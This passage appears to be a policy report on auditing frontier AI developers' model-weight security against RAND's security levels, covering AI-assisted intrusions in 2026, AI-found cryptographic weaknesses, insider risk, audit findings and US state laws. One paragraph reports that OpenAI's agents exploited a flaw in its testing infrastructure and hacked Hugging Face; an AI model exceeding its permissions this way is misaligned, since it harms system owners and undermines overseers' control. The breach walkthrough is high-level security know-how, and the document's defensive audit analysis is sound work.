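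In 2024, RAND marked some attacks as likely to change very quickly. Exploiting software flaws was not among them, but much of the evidence from 2026 is about this kind of attack.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models that it had disrupted since December. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes individual hackers who kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Some breaches took two to three hours, and one person could handle dozens of victims at once.

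| Attackers | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| The same group | Used AI agents to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Produced more than a dozen "possible zero-day findings" with one automated process | A month |
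| Russian-speaking criminals | Targeted roughly 30 AI companies to get access to an unreleased Claude model | About 4 days |

AI changed the speed and scale of these attacks more than the methods. None of the intrusions relied on a new technique. Many involved stolen credentials or unpatched devices, and RAND's lower benchmarks already address both. Anthropic also reported that every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed. But none of the intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models, and the company can see only misuse of its own products.

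Cheaper attempts raise the risk of a breach even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal group has $1 million, and a serious attempt on a company costs that much and has a 5 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, the group can afford ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

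The evidence about the strongest models is thinner. CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Mythos identified some of the vulnerabilities within hours. The claim comes from one official, and its importance depends on how serious the flaws were and how much access the testers gave the model. A model that starts with an account and the system's code has an easier task than an outside spy, and finding a flaw is only one step towards stealing anything.

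### The break-in at OpenAI

Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems on 25 July 2026. They published their account in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026). The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers examined OpenAI's public help forum. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the forum's image decoder lacked a fix that the decoder's developers had made the year before.
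2. By uploading a specially made image, the researchers ran their own code on the forum's server.
3. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who used the forum.
4. Through one employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, they proposed a harmless change to the company's internal code to prove that they had access.

The three attackers did not report reaching any model weights. Their work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they used less than $3,000 of AI. Both figures are within RAND's limits for OC2, although OC2 assumes one attacker instead of three. The comparison leaves out the team's pay and the few months it had spent studying AI companies.

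A new model made the second step possible. The first version of the attack worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum but not on OpenAI's, which stored program data at random places in memory to make such attacks harder. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and it quickly got around this safeguard, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. An auditor who had tried the attack with the older model would have seen it fail, and that result would have been out of date within a day.

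Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that the headlines gave the AI too much credit. People chose the target, a fix for the decoder already existed, and the sign-on flaw was OpenAI's own mistake. On this view, a rating that treated the route as closed would have been wrong from the start rather than lapsing later. Trent is largely right about the causes, but RAND's levels depend on the resources an attack requires, and the AI seems to have reduced them. An auditor could also easily have missed the decoder flaw, because the decoder's developers had not labelled the fix as a security fix, so a check for overdue security updates might have found nothing.

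The researchers reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them, and OpenAI fixed the one in its own systems about 14 hours later. The researchers received $6,500, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award was only for the flaw in its own systems. An auditor should read such exclusions closely, because real attackers can start from the excluded systems.

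### An SL3 rating from 2024

Suppose a developer had every control on the SL3 list in 2024, and ten experts attacked it for four months without getting the weights. That is 40 person-months of work, about as much as an OC3 operation involves. The table shows how much work attackers could do, in 2024 person-months, if AI made each of them more productive. It counts an OC2 operation as one person working for one month.

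| Gain from AI | OC2: one person, one month | OC3: ten people, four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 person-month | 40 person-months |
| 10 times | 10 | 400 |
| 30 times | 30 | 1,200 |
| 40 times | 40 | 1,600 |

If attackers' productivity has risen tenfold, the experts' failed attack in 2024 involved only a tenth of the work an OC3 group can now do. After a thirtyfold gain, an OC3 group can do as much work as an OC4 operation could in 2024 (about 100 person-years). After a fortyfold gain, one person can do in a month what took the ten experts four months. In each case, the developer still meets the SL3 benchmark, but the auditor no longer has good evidence that the developer meets the SL3 definition.

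Nobody has measured the real gain from AI, and it must differ between kinds of attack. AI can write an exploit, but a criminal group still has to find an employee who will take a bribe, and a burglar has to get past the guards. AI also doesn't give criminals a state's legal cover or intercepted communications. A large gain could therefore bring a criminal group close to a 2024 state operation in hacking while leaving it far behind in espionage.

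Some controls will also go out of date sooner than others. Software updates, monitoring and code review work only if the developer is quicker or more careful than the attacker. If a breach takes three hours, a security team that checks its alerts once a day will usually be too late. A hardware limit on outgoing data depends much less on the attacker's skill, because even the best AI can't send a file faster than the limit allows. The protection would weaken only if someone learned to compress a useful copy of the model into a far smaller file.

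Defenders can use AI too. In an August 2026 letter, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic predicted that attacks using AI would become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, but they also wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A developer that uses a strong model to search its own systems for weaknesses before attackers can get one might keep its level or even improve on it. A developer can have every control on the 2024 list without doing this, so the auditor should ask about it.

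### Encryption that might need replacing

AI can also weaken a control by finding a fault in the mathematics behind it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026 to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, that had fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

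The disclosures in December were more serious. The NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to an Axios article copied in interstice's *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). Officials saw no immediate threat, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), but the NSA urged operators of national security systems to replace vulnerable algorithms sooner.

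Several controls on the RAND scale rest on encryption. Which of them would fail depends on the algorithm:

| Control | What encryption does | If the algorithm fails |
|---|---|---|
| SL1: encrypted weights | Makes a stolen file or intercepted transfer unreadable | The thief can read it |
| SL2: hardware security keys | Proves who is logging in | An attacker can forge a login |
| SL4: confidential computing | Hides the weights in memory and proves which code is running | An attacker can read the weights or fake the proof |

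Isolated networks, guards and hardware limits on outgoing data would still work. The SL5 Standard's pair of encryption devices from different suppliers might fail, because a weakness in an algorithm they share would defeat both.

Encrypted transfers are a special case because the theft can happen years before the encryption fails. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted communications. Suppose a state recorded a developer's model in transit between two data centres in 2025 and learns to decrypt the recording in 2028. An auditor who found in 2025 that nobody could steal the weights in transit would have been wrong, and switching to a new encryption algorithm in 2027 would not have protected the recording. The harm might be limited, though, since a three-year-old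 model will probably be far behind the best.

An auditor can prepare by asking for a list of every algorithm the developer uses and the controls that depend on each. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's advice starts with such an inventory. The auditor should also ask the developer to replace one algorithm in a test system, because HAWK was a newer design and moving to newer algorithms once may not be enough. Some equipment can't change algorithms at all. The NSA warned that it may be impossible to secure some devices bought today, and owners of older YubiKeys already have that problem.

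### New lists or new attacker labels

If the security measures listed for SL3 no longer stop OC3 attackers, RAND could either make its lists stricter or keep them and redefine the attackers each level is meant to stop. Under the second option, SL3 might mean protection against three people with AI instead of ten without it.

Changing the labels would be easier for developers. A company that had spent two years implementing a list of security measures would keep its level, and auditors could compare results from different years. But each level would represent less security over time. For example, Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL3 for models that accelerate AI research would become weaker even if its wording stayed the same.

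It would also be hard to find the right label, because AI helps much more with some attacks than with others. The 2024 list might still stop ten people who rely on bribery but fail against three who rely on hacking, so no single team size describes both cases.

Stricter lists avoid these problems but have drawbacks. Someone has to organise new rounds of expert consultation, and a company can drop a level even though its security hasn't changed, as may have happened to Australian government bodies when ASD tightened the Essential Eight. A developer might also finish a data centre just as the requirements for it change.

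Revising the lists is still the better remedy, because most people who cite a level want to know which attackers it stops. The task force behind the SL5 Standard did this when it kept RAND's OC5 figures and wrote new controls. Each list should be dated, so that a developer can say it meets the 2024 list for SL3 without implying that it can stop today's OC3 attackers. Under either remedy, RAND would need better evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

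### Secrets and insiders that the levels leave out

A rating can also become less useful because the threats it leaves out have grown. In July 2026, RAND published a separate set of five security levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker classes as the 2024 report but list 44 attack vectors instead of 38. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give an insight away. The experts consulted for the 2026 report therefore rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, whereas the 2024 experts gave amateurs little chance of getting weights through bribery.

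The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few employees know a whole method. At the top two levels, this could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

Someone who knows a developer's algorithmic insights may not need its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that knew the latest methods could match a $100 million model two years later with $12.5 million of computing, even if the original developer's weights remained secure.

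The OpenAI break-in is more relevant to insights than to weights. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that the code the researchers reached contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers chose to prove their access without reading any of them, but a thief would have read them. According to the Axios article, some US intelligence officials fear that China could steal another kind of secret, the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries. Neither of RAND's scales was designed to measure how well a company protects such discoveries.

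RAND's attacker classes also don't fit an AI system that acts against its developer from the inside. RAND defines the classes by the attacker's people, time and money, but an AI agent may already have access and needs no budget of its own. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the company's testing infrastructure weeks before they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

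SL3 limits how many employees can access the weights, but not how many agents can. If 20 people are allowed to copy the weights and each runs 50 agents with the same permissions, 1,000 agents may be able to copy them too. The risk can also rise if the developer gives those agents a more capable model, even if their permissions don't change.

### When to reassess

An auditor can't repeat a whole audit every time someone releases a new model. It is more practical to record which tests each conclusion depends on and repeat only the tests that a change affects.

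| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Attackers can get a model that is clearly better at hacking | The software attacks that failed last time, with the new model |
| A small group does something that the audit assumed only a larger one could do | All tests of that kind of attack |
| Researchers weaken an algorithm that the developer uses | Tests of every control that depends on it, and a review of past transfers |
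| The developer gives its agents new permissions or a more capable model | The insider tests, starting from an agent's account |
| The developer adds a data centre, a cloud provider or another copy of the weights | All tests that apply to the new location or copy |
| RAND or another body revises a list | A comparison with the old list, and tests of whatever is new |

The auditor won't learn of every change, since attackers have little reason to reveal what they can do. A rating therefore also needs an expiry date. CMMC's three-year validity period would be far too long for software tests, since Anthropic found that lone hackers had become much more capable in a single year. Six months seems reasonable for those tests and two years for guards and buildings, although both figures are rough judgements.

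Repeating the software tests can be inexpensive. The developer can save all failed attacks and have its red team retry them whenever a much stronger model comes out. Using AI for the OpenAI break-in cost less than $3,000, a small expense for a company that trains such models.

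## Writing the audit finding and deciding what may depend on it

An audit finding is the auditor's signed statement of what they checked, the criteria they used and the result. An auditor of a developer's model-weight security could sign three kinds of statement, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Kind of finding | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controls finding | "On 27 November 2026, the following 38 controls were in place for the following copies of the weights." | A test of each control for each copy |
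| Benchmark finding | "On that date, the company's security was consistent with the SL3 benchmark." | A test of every SL1, SL2 and SL3 control for every copy, a reason for each exclusion and a test of each substitute |
| Resistance finding | "OC3 attackers would probably fail to get the weights." | Test attacks at OC3 scale by outsiders and insiders, and an argument that they covered the main routes |

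A controls finding is about the past, and another auditor could check it by repeating the tests. A benchmark finding also depends on how the auditor interpreted RAND's vaguer items, such as "substantial funding", so the auditor should attach the thresholds they used. "Consistent with" is better wording than "certified at", because nobody has the authority to certify a RAND level.

A resistance finding is a prediction. An auditor can support one at SL1 and SL2 and sometimes at SL3, but rarely at SL4 or SL5, where testers can't rehearse an attack at full scale. Auditors also can't easily learn from their mistakes at these levels, because a developer may not notice for years that a state has stolen its weights.

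At SL4, the auditor can usually sign only a statement about a particular test, such as "Testers who controlled the server holding the weights failed to get a dummy file out in six weeks."

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors use two standard terms for how sure they are. Both appear in ISAE 3000, the main international standard for audits of things other than past financial accounts.

An auditor gives reasonable assurance after gathering enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The conclusion is stated positively, as in "In our opinion, the controls were in place." Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly interviews and document review, and leaves a higher risk of error. Its conclusion is stated negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the controls were not in place." Neither level of assurance is a guarantee,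 and neither corresponds to a fixed percentage.

The terms describe the auditor's evidence, not the developer's security. An auditor could have reasonable assurance that a company meets SL1 and nothing more.

The negative form is especially risky in a resistance finding, because an auditor who barely looked can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. Suppose that 30 percent of developers have a route to the weights that an OC4 attacker could use, and that a brief review would find such a route 20 percent of the time and a thorough audit 90 percent of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that a route exists is about 26 percent after the brief review and about 4 percent after the thorough audit.

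An auditor should therefore aim for reasonable assurance on the controls. For resistance, describing the attacks that testers tried is better than reporting that nobody noticed a problem.

### An argument from controls to the attacker

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often have to argue that a system is safe when they can't test it to destruction. They write an assurance case, which breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives reasons and evidence for each. An auditor can use the same method to reason from a list of controls to whether they would stop a particular attacker.

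Northmere, the fictional developer, guards most copies of its model well but lets 60 researchers copy the full weights. The main claim might be that an OC3 criminal group would probably fail to steal the weights from Northmere's public service.

| Smaller claim | Why the main claim needs it | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows every connection to these servers | A thief could use one that nobody tested | An automated scan; interviews with engineers | An unlisted maintenance connection |
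| Data can leave only slowly | An intruder still has to get the file out | A trial that sends random data through every account at once | A transfer faster than the limit |
| Staff would notice a slow theft in time | A patient thief could stay under the limit | A test theft, with the time to detection | Testers who go unnoticed for months |
| No one account can defeat both the limit and the alarms | Otherwise one stolen password might be enough | Testers start with an administrator's account | An administrator who can change both |
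| The test attacks were as strong as an OC3 operation | Weak testers would fail anyway | A record of their time, skills, budget and AI tools | A much stronger AI model that they did not have |

The argument is weaker than any one of the five claims it depends on. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent.

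An assurance case also helps the auditor find where an argument fails. The same argument fails for Northmere's research copy at the second claim, because researchers move the full model several times a day and nothing limits the transfer. At SL4, the weakest claim is usually the last one, about the strength of the test attacks.

Developers will often write these arguments themselves, and they may leave out inconvenient routes. The auditor should have someone who did not help write the argument try to refute it.

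### A model finding and a misleading one

Northmere's auditor could write this finding:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | Theft of the weights of Northmere's main model from its training, research, internal and public systems, 1 September to 27 November 2026 |
| Criteria | RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL1 to SL3, with our thresholds in Annex A |
| Opinion | Northmere met the SL2 benchmark, using one substitute control. It did not meet SL3. |
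| Serious gap | Any of 60 researchers, or anyone who takes over one of their computers, can copy the full weights from the research server. Our tester copied a dummy file this way. |
| Other gap | No decoy files |
| Attack tests | All 20 attacks at OC2 scale failed, so OC2 attackers would probably fail. OC3 attackers could use the research server. |
| Exclusions | Older models, sabotage, and misuse through ordinary accounts |
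| Confidence | Reasonable assurance on controls; moderate confidence about OC2 attackers, because one firm ran every attack |
| Expiry | 27 May 2027, or earlier if Northmere adds a copy of the weights or attackers get a much stronger AI model |
| Signed | The lead auditor |

Northmere's publicity team could turn the same audit into a much more flattering announcement:

| Announcement | What is wrong |
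|---|---|
| "Northmere has achieved 90 percent of SL3." | It did not meet SL3, and the percentage hides a route to the whole model. |
| "Independent experts certified our security." | They gave an opinion on one model over a stated period. Nobody certifies RAND levels. |
| "Our protections include SL4 measures." | Those measures protect the training site, not the research copy. |
| "Professional hackers attacked us 20 times and failed." | The attacks were at OC2 scale. A tester with a researcher's access succeeded. |
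| "The auditors suggested one improvement to a research system." | The "improvement" would close a route that 60 people could use to steal the model. |
| "We are already making that change." | A plan doesn't protect the weights today. |
| (No date) | Readers can't tell when the finding expires. |

Apart from "certified", most of these statements have some basis in the audit, so a reader who checked them one by one might not object. The auditor can reduce the risk by agreeing with Northmere in advance that it may quote the opinion only alongside the serious gap and the expiry date.

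### What other industries attach to an audit

A finding matters more when a contract or licence depends on it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines how US industries enforce security standards and outlines three ways to do the same for AI. It counts seven existing regimes, though its overview lists eight. They include the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records and payment cards.

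Several of these regimes relied on assessments that were weaker than they appeared. Under HIPAA, the US law on health records, the government at first mostly let organisations assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

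Regulators also lacked capacity. HIPAA applies to more than a million organisations, but at one point the government had only 60 investigators. Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use services without approval. An AI regime would have far fewer companies to inspect, which Mitch and colleagues think could allow closer supervision.

These cases are better evidence about how to get companies to comply than about what stops attackers. Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies were, so the researchers could not determine which kind of regime works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

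### What three AI regimes would need from an auditor

The three proposed regimes differ in who would have to take part and in how they would use RAND's levels.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of high-risk models, by law | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that volunteer |
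| Use of RAND's levels | Required controls roughly at SL3; security goals at SL3 and SL4 | Low tier: SL1–3. Moderate tier: SL4. High tier: SL5 | One possible source of controls, with no set level |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and red teams | Accredited private firms | Accredited private firms; an industry committee decides |
| Main penalties | Fines; a halt to training or deployment | Loss of authorisation | Loss of the certificate; publicity |
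| Finding needed | Benchmark finding for the controls; resistance finding for the goals | Benchmark finding for the tier, plus evidence on tampering | Benchmark finding that other auditors could reproduce |

The government-enforced regime would be the most demanding. One of its example goals is to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, stealing or altering the weights. This is stricter than RAND's definition of SL4, which requires only that most operations by such actors would likely fail. No auditor could honestly certify that a developer had met this goal. A regulator could instead ask for an assurance case and for test attacks of a stated size. It would also need to set the thresholds for controls in advance, because fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and a developer would dispute any threshold the auditor chose afterwards.

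Mitch and colleagues define the federal regime's three tiers by the harm that could follow if someone modified or compromised a model during development. But RAND's levels cover the theft of weights, so a developer could meet the level for its tier and still be vulnerable to an employee who plants a backdoor in the training data. The auditor would have to test for tampering separately.

The tiers also cause difficulties. The low tier covers everything from SL1 to SL3, so an agency could not tell from the tier alone whether a developer is prepared for attacks by criminal groups. The high tier, for Secret and Top Secret data, requires the equivalent of SL5, which RAND judged to be out of reach in 2024. If officials applied that requirement strictly, they might have to exclude every developer from work with this data. If they accepted weaker security as equivalent, agencies would be relying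 on a label that no longer had RAND's meaning.

Many models already reach federal agencies through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models this way without applying the full set of government controls to the systems where they build the models. An audit for this regime would therefore have to include the developer's training and research systems as well as the government cloud.

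Industry certification would depend most on auditors being consistent, because a public register would list the results side by side. The consortium could check this by having two firms audit the same developer, or by planting flaws to see whether auditors find them. Its committees would include people from leading developers, who might go easy on a rival in the hope of similar treatment. These members could also learn about a rival's weaknesses, so the developer under review should be able to withhold technical details from them.

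Mitch and colleagues also describe a fourth option, in which the government shares intelligence and lends its red teams but enforces no common standard. Auditors could then be more candid, because a developer would lose nothing by learning that it had failed.

### How rewards change what a pass means

If a contract depends on reaching SL3, a developer has a reason to meet the list as cheaply as possible. Suppose Northmere would win a $20 million contract with an SL3 finding. It could spend $5 million building a secure interface for its researchers, or it could spend $100,000 moving the research copy to a subsidiary and ask the auditor to leave the subsidiary out of the audit. If the auditor agrees, Northmere wins the same contract and saves $4.9 million, but 60 people can still take the model.

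Rewards can also make a pass weaker evidence of security. In the earlier example, 90 percent of secure companies and 40 percent of insecure ones met the SL3 benchmark, so a pass raised the auditor's estimate that a company is secure from 50 to 69 percent. If insecure companies learn to satisfy the list and 80 percent of them pass, a pass raises the estimate only to 53 percent.

Making the requirements more flexible doesn't solve this, because developers could use the freedom to spend less. Detailed rules can also be easier to understand and follow, as a security manager told Mitch and colleagues about the US rules for protecting classified information.

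It is probably better to keep the list but make it harder to pass without real protection. The buyer could set the scope of the audit and require the auditor to report every known open route to the weights. The auditor could publish the criteria but keep some test attacks secret until they happen. Whistleblowers would also help, since an employee is more likely than an auditor to know about a copy of the weights that the developer has not disclosed.

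A benchmark finding works better as a minimum requirement than as sufficient grounds for a risky decision. An agency could reasonably refuse to buy from a developer that falls well short of SL2. But a regulator deciding whether a company may train a much more dangerous model should also want evidence from attacks. It should assume that some states could steal the weights unless it has good reason to think otherwise.

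### What current laws require

Three US states have laws on advanced AI that address weight security, but none sets a RAND level. Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

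The Act requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they protect "unreleased model weights" from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This covers both kinds of OC3 attacker, as well as tampering. But the Act doesn't specify how capable an attacker the protections should stop, or how reliably they should do so. It also doesn't define "unreleased", so an auditor would have to decide whether the word covers the weights of a model that the public can use but not download.

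The Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, describe the method used and sign the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and its payment to the auditor can't depend on the result. These rules would produce several parts of a good finding, but they don't require anyone to attack the developer's systems. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" without choosing between reasonable and limited assurance. It also requires auditors to have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, but doesn't mention expertise in stopping theft.

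A RAND level could still become binding in Illinois if a developer puts one in its framework, because the Act requires developers to follow what they publish. Suppose two developers each have a research copy like Northmere's. One has written "We meet the SL3 benchmark for every copy of our weights", and the other "We use appropriate access controls". The auditor would have to report a material deviation by the first developer, but might find that the second had substantially complied. Developers therefore have a reason to be vague, because the one that made the more useful promise is worse off.

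The Act also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Northmere's framework promised SL3, its flattering announcement could be a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

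California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the same wording on unreleased weights. So does New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither requires an audit like the one in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. If so, that standard mainly covers disclosure, because a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. The European code goes further and calls for developers to name the attackers they prepare for.

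Auditors also can't assume that a developer with no reported incidents has kept its weights safe. In Illinois and California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or another catastrophic harm covered by the law. A developer that discovers a theft before it causes such harm may not have to report it under these laws.

Federal law has started to tie defence contracts to AI security. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the defence policy act for 2026 orders the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, then build it into its contract rules and CMMC. Congress also told the department to weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). This mandate is the closest existing counterpart to RAND's proposal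 for federal authorisation. But the expansion of outside CMMC assessments is on hold, so developers may end up assessing their own security unless the department makes an exception for AI.
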